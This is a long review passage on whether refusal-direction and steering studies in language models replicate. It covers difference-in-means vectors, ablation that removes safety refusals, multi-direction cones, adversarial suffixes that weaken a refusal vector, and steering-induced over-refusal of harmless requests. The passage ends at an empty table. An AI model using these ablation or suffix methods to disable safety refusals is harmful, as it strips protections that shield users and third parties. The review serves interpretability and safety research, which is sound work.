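# Reproducibility of refusal and safety-steering studies: single models, small samples and disagreeing findings

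## What do refusal and steering studies measure, and what counts as replicating one?

A large language model first learns to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on chosen examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses requests that could cause harm, such as writing malware or a blackmail letter. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse. It is imperfect, so chat models still help with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

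Since about 2023, researchers have looked for the internal basis of refusal. They record the numbers a model computes while it processes a request, look for a pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and then alter it while the model writes its answer. If the model then refuses much less or much more often, the pattern plays some causal part in refusal. Most of this work takes its method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which reported that one such pattern controls refusal in every model tested. Later results have been less uniform. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the effect of this kind of intervention can change with the concept, the prompt template, the dataset and the layer.

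These studies mostly report three quantities. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The harmful-compliance rate, which many papers call attack success rate, is the share of harmful prompts that get real help. The refusal and harmful-compliance rates need not add up to 100 percent, because an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, when Arditi and colleagues asked an altered Llama-3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round. A judge, which can be a list of phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, sorts the answers into categories.

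### Directions in the residual stream

These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it twice, once from an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and once from a small feed-forward network. The list is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and researchers call its values at a given layer the activations.

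To find a candidate direction, they run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This is the difference in means. The prompts that go into it are the extraction prompts, and a separate set of test prompts measures its effect. Two interventions then use the vector. Steering adds it to an activation x, multiplied by a steering strength α:

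x′ = x + αr

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along r. With r̂ for the vector of length 1 that points the same way as r:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Suppose the stream held two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give (3, 5) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5), and two harmless prompts give (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful prompt at (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along r̂. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r̂ is zero. Steering the harmless prompt at (2, 0) with α = 1 gives (5, 4) and raises its component from 1.2 to 6.2, close to the harmful average of 6.4. Steering it with α = 2 gives (8, 8), with a component of 11.2, well above that of either harmful prompt.

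Subtracting r (α = −1) also lowers refusal, but it shifts every activation by the same 5 units. The harmless prompt at (2, 0) ends up at (−1, −4), where no ordinary prompt lies, whereas ablation moves it by only 1.2. Arditi and colleagues found a corresponding difference in Llama-3 8B. Both interventions cut the model's refusal score to 0.01, but ablation raised its prediction error on its own ordinary answers from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441.

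Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers because their formulas differ, so the same value of α can mean different things. Arditi and colleagues add r at its natural length, with no multiplier. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) multiplies α by the unit vector r̂, so in the example above α = 1 would move an activation by 1 unit instead of 5. In *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, an independent rerun, α is in the ablation formula, where 0.75 removes three quarters of the component. In Vauban's *Arditi Refusal Direction Lite Reproduction*, a small test of a software package, the sign is reversed, so a positive α pushes activations away from refusal.

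### The 2024 study

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Models in a family come from one developer and share much of their data and training method. For each model, the researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for extraction, plus 32 of each for validation. The harmful prompts came from public collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

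The procedure yields one candidate vector for each combination of layer and chat-template token after the user's instruction. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidates. The researchers scored every candidate on the validation prompts and kept the one whose ablation lowered refusal most, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to induce refusal on harmless prompts, ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80 percent of the layers. The last condition excludes vectors that only block the opening word of a refusal.

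In a forum comment, Arditi called this selection "the most finicky part" of the method and the part that satisfied him least. The choices he lists there for Llama 3 do not all match the paper. For the 70B model he gives layer 37, but the published table gives layer 25. For the 8B model the layer matches but the token position differs. These differences need not affect the conclusion, since several candidates may work about equally well, but they mean that a model's "refusal direction" is partly the result of a search.

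For the main test, they ablated the chosen vector at every layer and token and ran the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. For the reverse test, they added the vector at one layer and ran 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. The models wrote up to 512 tokens with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token instead of sampling. They scored the answers in two ways. The first counted an answer as a refusal if any of twelve phrases, such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", appeared anywhere in it. The second used Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, to label each answer safe or unsafe.

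In Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe from 0.97 to 0.15. Refusal fell across the other models too, and adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. On another benchmark, however, the altered Llama-2 models complied far less often when their default system prompt was included than when it was left out.

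The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its discussion of limits, which calls the work "more of an existence proof" that such a direction exists than a careful study of how to extract it. According to the paper, the extraction relies on heuristics and is probably not optimal, and the findings may not hold for untested models, especially larger or proprietary ones. The paper also leaves open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. This is plausible because, in the four models checked, the same direction already separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base version, before any fine-tuning, and base models do not refuse. It is also disputed whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this question with separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

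### Four ways to repeat it

The 2024 result bundles several claims together, and somebody who repeats the study can test one of them while leaving the rest alone.

Running the same code on the same model tests whether the published numbers follow from the published procedure. Under greedy decoding, the rerun should reproduce those numbers almost exactly. If it does not, the likely causes are a bug, an unreported setting or a different software version. Even a perfect match does not show that the finding holds for other prompts.

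Repeating a study with new prompts tests whether its finding applies to refusal in general or only to the instructions in the original sample. New extraction prompts test the direction itself, because a difference in means between AdvBench and Alpaca captures their differences in topic and style as well as in harmfulness. New test prompts keep the direction fixed and test how widely its effect holds.

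Repeating a study on a new model tests whether its finding generalises, which is the claim most readers care about and the hardest to settle. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because research and commercial interests decide which models exist. Success in five model families is therefore weaker evidence than success in five randomly drawn models would be. The experimenter must also decide what to hold constant. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a steering experiment on one model and an attempt to repeat it on four more. The researchers retuned α for each model because the vector's length differed between models. They call the results "partial replications" and add that a search over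 settings for each model might give better vectors. That may well be true, but it makes a failed replication hard to recognise, because a weak result can always be blamed on poor tuning.

Relabelling the old answers with a new judge tests whether the model refused less or only used the usual refusal wording less often. This kind of repetition takes the least work because it needs no new answers. The same authors did a version of it by hand, reading a sample of the answers that their phrase-based classifier had labelled as non-refusals to separate real compliance from mislabelled safe deflections.

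Authors use "replicate" for all of this and for looser things too. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats work in which the AI company Anthropic steered its model Claude 3 Sonnet with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. The paper uses Llama 3.1 8B and different autoencoders, and reports replicating the results "qualitatively". That description is fair, because the study supports the claim that the technique can steer another model but cannot check any of the original numbers.

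### What small reruns have found

The closest thing to a rerun on the original model starts from the notebook that accompanied *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the forum post in which Arditi and colleagues first described the work. This attempt keeps the notebook's model, Qwen-1.8B-Chat, but uses new extraction prompts and a new judge, so it combines three of the four kinds of repetition. The new prompts were 1,000 pairs generated with a DeepSeek model, and the two prompts in each pair were as alike as possible except in intent. A DeepSeek model also scored the answers to 100 harmful test prompts for compliance, at 0, 0.5 or 1.

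The best setting, at layer 15, reached a mean compliance of 0.91. Arditi and colleagues list the same layer for this model. I would put more weight on that agreement than on the 0.91, which is the best result from a sweep over layers and strengths and is not the same measure as the original's refusal score.

 The match in layers is harder to get by luck.

The same rerun shows that a small coding detail can change the result. Running prompts in batches requires padding the shorter ones, and the author extracted vectors both with and without padding. At layer 15 and above, the two versions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). At layer 8, the similarity was only 0.69, so a study that took its vector from that layer would have got a noticeably different one depending on whether it used padding, even with the same prompts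 and model.

The tables barely support the author's further conclusion that closely matched prompt pairs give slightly better results than unrelated ones. At layer 14 with α = 1, compliance was 0.894 with matched pairs and 0.896 with unrelated ones, although coherence was a little higher with matched pairs. Pairing itself cannot affect the vector, which changes only if the prompts do, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

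In *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms*, the same author applied the method to other models. Peak compliance was about 96 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, 90 percent for Gemma 2B and 80 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, but 39 percent for Phi-3-mini, 21 percent for Llama-3.2-1B and 15 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. The author takes the low figures as a sign that refusal in those models occupies several dimensions. Removing four directions at once from Llama-3.2-1B raised compliance only to 36 percent, which leaves most of the refusals unexplained.

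Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, changed the model but kept the prompt sources, AdvBench and Alpaca. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, ablation lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 1.00 to 0.00, and steering raised refusal of harmless prompts from 0.16 to 0.84. In a second run with freshly sampled prompts, the rates after these interventions were 0.12 and 0.94. As a control, Leung repeated the interventions with a random vector of matched length. Ablating this vector left refusal of harmful prompts at 1.00, and adding it left refusal of harmless prompts at 0.09.

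Leung's random-vector control is informative for steering but weaker for ablation than Leung suggests. Ablation uses only a vector's direction, so matching the random vector's length makes no difference. In a space of a thousand dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 3 percent of the activation's length, so removing it hardly affects the model. Leung's judge also counts an answer as a refusal only if it opens with a refusal phrase, whereas Arditi and colleagues looked for the phrase anywhere in the answer. Leung does not mention this difference.

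Vauban was a very small test, using four prompts of each kind on a model with half a billion parameters. Steering towards refusal raised the rate of refusal-style answers from 0.25 to 0.50, which is one extra answer out of four, and steering away from refusal changed nothing. The write-up claims only a limited signal on one model and lists what it did not replicate, including the 13-model sweep.

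### Models that rarely refuse

Leung had first tried another model, Gemma 3 1B, but could not test it because it refused only about 40 percent of the harmful prompts before any intervention. Leung's decision rule, fixed in advance, required ablation to lower the refusal rate by at least 50 percentage points. That was impossible from a starting rate of 40 percent, however well the direction worked. Leung recorded the model as untestable and did not change the threshold.

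A low baseline can also distort the extracted direction. If a model answers most of the harmful extraction prompts, the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts may capture harmful subject matter and little about refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* avoids this problem by contrasting refused and non-refused prompts instead. The measured baseline can also be low because the judge misses refusals. Gemma 3 1B may have refused more often than the measured 40 percent, in answers that did not open with a listed phrase.

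A compliance score measured only after an intervention doesn't show how much the intervention changed. A model that helps with half of all harmful requests before an ablation will still score 50 percent if the ablation does nothing. Neither write-up of the Qwen-1.8B rerun tabulates compliance for the unaltered models, so it is unclear how much of the spread between 15 and 96 percent comes from the intervention.

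One remedy is to test only on prompts that the model refuses without intervention. Arditi and colleagues describe such a filter for their validation and test sets, which dropped harmful prompts on which the model was more likely to begin with something other than a refusal. They also report results on all 100 JailbreakBench prompts, so it is uncertain how far the filter affected the main test. Filtering changes the claim from how much the overall refusal rate fell to what share of the original refusals the intervention removed. If ablation cuts one model's refusals from 40 prompts out of 100 to 2, and another's from 95 to 5, the overall refusal rates fall by 38 and 90 points. In both models, ablation removed about 95 percent of the original refusals, though the first estimate rests on 40 prompts instead of 95.

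## Is refusal controlled by one direction or several?

The claim that a single direction controls refusal can be understood in a weaker or a stronger sense. The weaker claim is that a model refuses when researchers add one particular vector and stops refusing when they remove it. The stronger claim is that this vector is also the only one, so no unrelated vector would have the same effect and no refusals would survive its removal. Arditi and colleagues tested the weaker claim in 2024, and it has held up fairly well for harmful requests. The later papers that report several directions mostly contradict the stronger claim, which the 2024 experiments did not test.

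### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other vectors that control refusal. They started from a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, making many small changes that each lower an error score, rather than averaging activations. A vector scored well if removing it made the model answer harmful prompts, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left the answers to harmless prompts unchanged. On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, the trained vectors did about as well as difference-in-means vectors under ablation and better on average under subtraction. They also had smaller side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ablating the difference-in-means vector lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 55.8 to 47.8, while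 ablating the trained vector lowered it to 51.4.

The researchers then trained several perpendicular vectors b₁ to bₙ together, so that every mixture of them would also work:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

Mixtures of two vectors fill a wedge, and mixtures of three or more fill what the paper calls a concept cone. The weights in a mixture cannot be negative, because subtracting a vector would work against refusal. To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 vectors from it at random, ablated each in turn and measured harmful compliance on JailbreakBench. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested.

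The figure of five dimensions depends on how weak a vector can be and still be included, because the weakest vectors in a cone got worse with each added dimension. This decline was faster in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Larger models supported bigger cones, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers (5,120 in the 14B Qwen model against 1,536 in the 1.5B one), which leaves more room for perpendicular vectors.

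A cone is consistent with the modest reading, since each vector in it is enough by itself to control refusal, but it rules out a unique refusal direction. It is less clear whether a cone also shows several mechanisms, because perpendicular vectors can feed the same one. For example, a later layer can read one vector and write the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence when they trained a vector perpendicular to the difference in means. Ablating either vector weakened the other in later layers.

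They therefore set a stricter test, called representational independence. Two vectors pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several vectors that passed and lowered refusal much more than random vectors did, although each new one had less effect than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these vectors together raised harmful compliance further, and ablating four or more raised it above the level reached with the difference-in-means vector. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar increase.

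That contrast is the best evidence for more than one mechanism. Its main weakness is that the training targets came from the difference in means. The researchers ablated or added that vector to get examples of compliant and refusing answers, so every new vector learned to reproduce effects of the old one. The paper lists the shared targets as a limitation. Gradient descent might also find vectors that disrupt refusal but normally play little part in it. To check this, the researchers searched for prompt suffixes that weaken the first independent vector, and the suffixes they found got past refusal 36 percent of the time. But they had rewarded the search both for weakening the vector and for getting a compliant answer. The result shows that text can affect the vector, but not whether ordinary prompts do.

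### Recognising harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of plurality, in which models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. It compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last of the chat-template tokens that follow it. Leaving out the template tokens reduced refusal of harmful AdvBench prompts from 96.0 to 58.9 percent in Llama-3 8B, from 98.0 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2 7B and from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama-2 7B.

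To find out what each position encodes, they used harmful prompts that the models had accepted and harmless prompts that they had refused. At the end of the instruction, these prompts grouped by whether they were harmful, but at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model had refused them. A difference in means gave a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

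Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless prompts could make a model refuse. At the best layers in Llama-3, the harmfulness direction raised refusal to 94 percent and the refusal direction raised it to 100 percent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. To separate the directions' causal effects, the researchers appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

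The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because the vector pushed the model towards agreeing, the opposite of what a plain refusal vector would do. The result for the refusal direction is more ambiguous because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. If the refusal direction raised both the internal signal of harm and the tendency to open with a negative word, the two effects would work against each other, and an unchanged "No" could hide the first. Zhao and colleagues report similar results with other wordings and models, but neutral answers such as A and B would address the problem directly.

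They also fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal and the refusal representation both barely moved. Because neither moved much, this result doesn't add evidence that the two are separate. This kind of fine-tuning seems to act on something other than these two directions, or at a later point in the model's computation.

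On Zhao and colleagues' account, the vectors that Arditi and colleagues took from the template tokens mostly represented refusal. If so, the two papers are compatible, because one direction near the decision can control the outcome while another, earlier in the prompt, represents one of the reasons for it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* looks beyond harmful requests to the many others that chat models decline. The researchers built 11 categories from four public prompt collections. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests beyond the model's abilities, including "humanizing" ones that treat the model as a person. Two cover incomplete or unanswerable requests, and the last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal.

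They computed a difference-in-means vector for each category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones. In Gemma, where they compared the 11 vectors with one another, typical cosine similarities were 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between XSTest and incomplete requests.

Much of this spread comes from the wider definition of refusal. The low similarities are mostly between a safety category and a non-safety one. The four categories from SorryBench, a collection of unsafe requests, have similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another, and Zhao and colleagues likewise found similar refusal directions across types of risk. Someone who studied only harmful requests could reasonably report one refusal direction in the same model where this study reports eleven.

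To test the vectors, the researchers assembled 200 prompts in four groups of 50: harmful prompts that the unaltered model refused, harmful ones it answered, benign ones it refused and benign ones it answered, so refusal and over-refusal both start at 50 percent. They judged the answers with WildGuard, a trained classifier. For ablation, they used a separate pool of prompts that each model had refused and counted how many of those refusals disappeared. The table gives both results for six of the 11 directions and for the mixed direction discussed below.

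| Direction | Added: refusal / over-refusal, % (Gemma; Llama; Qwen) | Removed: refusals that disappeared, % (Gemma; Llama; Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100/100; 99/100; 94/97 | 1.8; 14.1; 12.5 |
| Help with crimes | 100/100; 100/100; 97/100 | 14.1; 39.1; 48.3 |
| Hate speech | 100/100; 100/100; 97/100 | 0.4; 19.1; 6.5 |
| Humanizing requests | 100/97; 88/85; 96/100 | 0.4; 19.5; 1.3 |
| Incomplete requests | 92/94; 65/70; 50/47 | 0.0; 17.6; 1.3 |
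| XSTest | 98/100; 100/100; 96/100 | 4.0; 32.9; 73.5 |
| Mixed categories | not reported | 81.1; 69.5; 87.1 |

Adding almost any of the directions at these strengths makes a model refuse nearly every request, harmful or not. The clear exception is the direction for incomplete requests, which had a modest effect on Llama and essentially none on Qwen. The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether a model refuses, but differ in how they make it refuse. On Gemma, for instance, the humanizing direction made the model cite its own limits when refusing, while most safety directions made it cite harm or the law. The stated reasons varied less on Llama, where safety was the most common reason for nine of the 11 directions.

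Ablation eliminated between 0 and 73.5 percent of refusals, depending on the direction and the model, which does not look at all like control by a single direction. The vector from mixed categories removed far more refusals than the others, and the researchers take this as a sign that all kinds of refusal share a core.

The main text says the mixed vector came from sampling all 11 categories equally, but the appendix lists the same three figures for vectors made from prompts chosen in other ways. The 87.1 percent for Qwen comes from a curated set of prompts from one collection, WildGuardMix. The figures for Llama and Gemma are each the best of five random draws under a method that also filters prompts by their form. Equal sampling without that filter eliminated an average of 35.0 percent of refusals in Qwen, 37.9 in Llama and 45.8 in Gemma over five draws. The appendix also gives 91.8 percent,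 not 73.5, for the XSTest direction on Qwen. Each model therefore seems to have a single vector whose removal affects most refusals, but mixing the categories is not a reliable way to find it.

Another ablation test examined the shared core more directly by removing one safety-derived direction and measuring refusal in each category separately. Gemma had refused all of these prompts beforehand. After the ablation, its refusal rate fell to between 0 and 15 percent for the safety categories and XSTest, and to between 34 and 45 percent for the four non-safety categories. The loss of more than half of the non-safety refusals, but not all of them, suggests that safety and non-safety refusal share only part of their mechanism. The Llama and Qwen results are harder to interpret because the researchers selected prompts that Gemma had refused and did not measure how often the other two models refused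 them before the ablation.

This result also seems inconsistent with the 1.8 percent in the table. Both tests used Gemma and a direction built from safety prompts, yet removing one vector eliminated nearly all safety refusals and removing the other eliminated almost none. The category of prompts used to build a vector is evidently not a good guide to how much removing it will reduce refusals.

### How two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 can have the same effect

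Vectors that point in quite different directions can have the same effect when added and different effects when removed, as a small example shows.

Suppose an activation holds three numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first is above 2. The other two affect only the wording. When the second is high, the model mentions the law in its refusal, and when the third is high, it mentions its own limits. The vectors u = (1, 1, 0) and v = (1, 0, 1) have a dot product of 1, and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

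A harmless prompt sits at (1, 0, 0), and the model answers it. Adding 5u moves it to (6, 5, 0), and adding 5v moves it to (6, 0, 5). The model refuses in both cases but for different stated reasons, and a table of refusal rates would show no difference between the vectors. The model also refuses a harmful prompt at (6, 4, 0), on legal grounds. Ablating u moves this prompt to (1, −1, 0), and the model complies, but ablating v moves it to (3, 4, −3), and the model still refuses.

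For two vectors to have the same effect when added, they only have to share the part that triggers refusal in later layers. For ablation, a vector also has to match where the prompt's activation lies. Increasing the steering strength can make up for a poor match in addition, but ablation has no strength to adjust. If the refusal signal lies along one vector, adding a second vector with cosine c to it supplies only c times as much of the signal, so doubling the strength makes up for a cosine of 0.5. Ablating the second vector leaves 1 − c² of the original signal, or 75 percent for a cosine of 0.5 and 19 percent for a cosine of 0.9. Real models are not this linear, and the formula cannot explain why ablating Gemma's hate-speech direction left nearly all refusals in place when the crime direction, at a cosine of 0.92, removed 14 percent. But it does show why studies that add vectors will tend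 to find one mechanism and studies that remove them will tend to find several.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, looked for such a shared part in real models. For both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they obtained three refusal vectors at the same layer. One was a difference in means, and the other two were trained in different ways on example answers. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, the researchers estimated how much of the steering effect passes through each connection between the model's attention heads, feed-forward blocks and output. They then built a subnetwork, or circuit, from the most important connections, and needed about a tenth of all connections to reproduce at least 85 percent of the effect.

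The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90 percent or more, as a share of the smaller circuit. A circuit found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10 percent. The researchers could set most of a vector's entries to zero (about 85 percent in Gemma and 96 percent in Llama) and keep most of its effect. These remaining entries overlapped across the three methods more than expected by chance.

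This resembles the toy example, with the surviving entries as the first number. It is limited evidence for a single mechanism because all three vectors were applied at the same layer and targeted the same behaviour. The circuits therefore show a common route from that layer to the output, but not how many routes lead into the layer. Cheng and colleagues also added and subtracted vectors but did not ablate them, and the other studies found differences when they used ablation.

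The common part can also be studied with sparse autoencoders. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes rebuilding each category's direction from features that fire more often on refused prompts than on answered benign ones. The rebuilt directions matched the originals with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. The researchers also ranked the features for each category and compared the top 1,000 of 16,384. At one layer, they report that 878 features appear on all 11 lists. That number cannot be right as it stands, because another table for the same layer shows two lists sharing only 787. Even 787 would be a large overlap, but 1,000 features is a long list for this comparison. The steering vectors used only the top ten, and features lower on the list may barely distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

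### Agreement at saturation

Refusal rates cannot go above 100 percent. If researchers steer hard enough, a strong vector and a weak one both reach that limit, so their results agree regardless of how similar the vectors are. In the toy example, a vector whose first number is half as large needs twice the strength to push a prompt past the refusal threshold, but the refusal rates are identical once both vectors push every prompt past it.

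In the Gemma results, how much the directions differed in over-refusal depended on the steering strength. At α = 100, the strength used for the main comparison, over-refusal was at least 93 percent for all 11 directions. At α = 30, it ranged from 38 percent for incomplete requests to 82 percent for unqualified advice, while refusal of harmful prompts stayed between 91 and 99 percent. Researchers who reported only the α = 30 results could have concluded from the same vectors and prompts that the directions behave very differently.

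The researchers acknowledge this in their appendix, where they say that the directions' curves differ at moderate strength and become nearly identical at high strength. They maintain that every direction has the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, and that some directions just move along it faster. Comparing the directions at equal over-refusal instead of equal strength supports this claim. The crime direction reached 66 percent over-refusal at α = 30, with 98 percent of harmful prompts refused, while the humanizing direction reached 66 percent at α = 60, with 100 percent refused.

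This is a weak test, however, because refusal of harmful prompts was already 89 percent or higher at the weakest strength in the table, which left hardly any room for the directions to differ on that measure. The table also conflicts with the design of the test set, under which both rates should start at 50 percent. At α = 10, over-refusal was between 20 and 29 percent, and it is hard to see how a small amount of steering towards refusal would halve it.

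The directions look less alike in Llama, where refusal rates are further from the ceiling. At α = 1, all 11 directions had over-refusal of 30 to 34 percent, but refusal of harmful prompts ranged from 46 percent with the direction for incomplete requests to 60 percent with the one for help with crimes. If these rates are correct, some directions are better than others at picking out harmful prompts. However, the accuracy figures in the same table do not match what the paper's formula gives for these rates, so one of the columns is probably defined incorrectly. Until somebody repeats the sweep, the claim that the directions act as "one knob" is well supported for strong steering but uncertain for the moderate steering that a developer would want.

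### Refusing because the prompt says so

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) report the largest number of dimensions, in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. As researchers use more directions, control should improve up to that number and then level off, whether they steer by adding the directions or by removing them. They count an answer as a success only if it shows the intended change and is still coherent.

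One study tested one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 test prompts per setting and three sampled answers to each prompt. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and adding more made little difference. Three standard ways of summarising the activation differences gave different vectors. All three vectors worked on Qwen, and two worked on Llama. These results fit both the modest reading of Arditi and colleagues' claim and Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that the working vector is not unique.

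Wang and colleagues use "refusal in general contexts" for a different kind of refusal. They told the model to refuse every request, whatever the topic, and then asked it, for example, to compare nuclear fission with fusion. Even five directions did not reliably control this kind of refusal.

The experiments differed in both the type of refusal and the method used to compute the vectors. For safety refusals, the researchers contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues did. For general refusals, they paired the same harmless question with a refusal and with a helpful answer, then compared the activations at the end of the two texts. A vector taken from the end of a finished refusal may capture features of the text without capturing what leads a model to write it. The Llama results suggest this, because removing the general-refusal directions failed in all four test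 settings, including plain harmful requests, where removing a single safety direction succeeds. The choice of vectors therefore explains at least part of the failure, and the number of dimensions that general refusal occupies is still unknown. On Qwen, removal did change refusals, but removing three or more directions also made answers less coherent.

A second comparison in the paper avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues removed the safety directions, which had worked in the safety test, from a model instructed to refuse everything. This did little to stop the refusals. Both tests used the same directions, so the difference in results must come from the kind of refusal.

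Wang and colleagues' result may not show that refusal has a complex geometry. A model that declines to explain fusion because the prompt told it to decline everything is following an instruction. We wouldn't expect removing a safety direction to stop a model from answering in French when told to, and an order to refuse may work in much the same way. Wang and colleagues can fairly reply that the refusals read the same whether the model is following an instruction or refusing for safety reasons, and that an unqualified claim about "the refusal direction" should hold for both.

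### What is still in dispute

Comparing the studies' definitions and interventions resolves several of the apparent contradictions. The cosine of 0.13 between the vectors for general safety and incomplete requests measures only the angle between them, so both can still cause refusal when added. One dimension can succeed on harmful requests even if five fail on instructed refusal. A model can also have a separate harmfulness direction and a single refusal direction that comes after it.

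Researchers disagree about whether refusal of harmful requests depends on one mechanism or several. Defenders of one mechanism can point out that Wang and colleagues gained almost nothing from using extra directions, that very different vectors used nearly the same circuit in Cheng and colleagues' models, and that Wollschläger and colleagues trained their independent vectors to imitate the original one. The best reply is that Wang and colleagues built their directions from differences in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, so they would miss a mechanism that contributes little to those differences, but gradient descent can find it. Also, if the independent vectors all captured the same mechanism, removing several together should have gained no more than removing several difference-in-means vectors did.

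That reply is good, but the combined removal that supports it was tested in only one model, with 2 billion parameters. A more direct experiment would first ablate the difference in means and keep only the harmful prompts that the model still refuses. It would then test whether ablating an independent vector removes those refusals when ablating an equal number of random vectors does not. The answers used to train the independent vector would have to come from a source other than the difference in means.

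Harm and refusal are also less separate than Zhao and colleagues' title suggests. Cheng and colleagues translated the effect of their refusal vectors on attention heads into words, found terms for both prohibition and harm, and concluded that the two are intertwined in refusal steering. Zhao and colleagues could answer that refusals normally mention the harm involved, so a vector that produces refusals will promote such terms even if it does not change the model's judgement of the request. Their test with "Certainly" and "No" supports this answer, subject to the doubt about the word "No".

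Researchers disagree about how much refusals unrelated to safety share a mechanism with safety refusals. The Gemma result supports a common core, since one safety-derived vector removed more than half of the unrelated refusals. The 34 to 45 percent that survived may come from a separate mechanism, but the vector may also have missed part of a shared one, so the present vectors can do little to settle the question. By the formula above, a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to the true direction would leave 36 percent of the signal behind, even in a model with only one refusal direction.

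## Does a finding on one model hold on others?

Arditi and colleagues lowered refusal in all 13 chat models they tested by ablating one direction per model. Most later studies have used one to four models, and the size of the effect often differs widely between models under the same procedure. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models, and some arises because a procedure suits certain models better than others. With so few models, the two are hard to tell apart.

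### One direction removed from four models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran the most direct comparison, on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: OLMo-3 from the research institute Ai2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. For each model, Reblitz-Richardson computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the last prompt token, then edited the weights of a single layer, chosen by a sweep, so that it could no longer write anything along that direction. The table gives the refusal rate on held-out harmful requests and the accuracy on 48 moral questions with fixed answer options.

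| Model | Layer edited | Refusal rate | Share of refusals removed | Moral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
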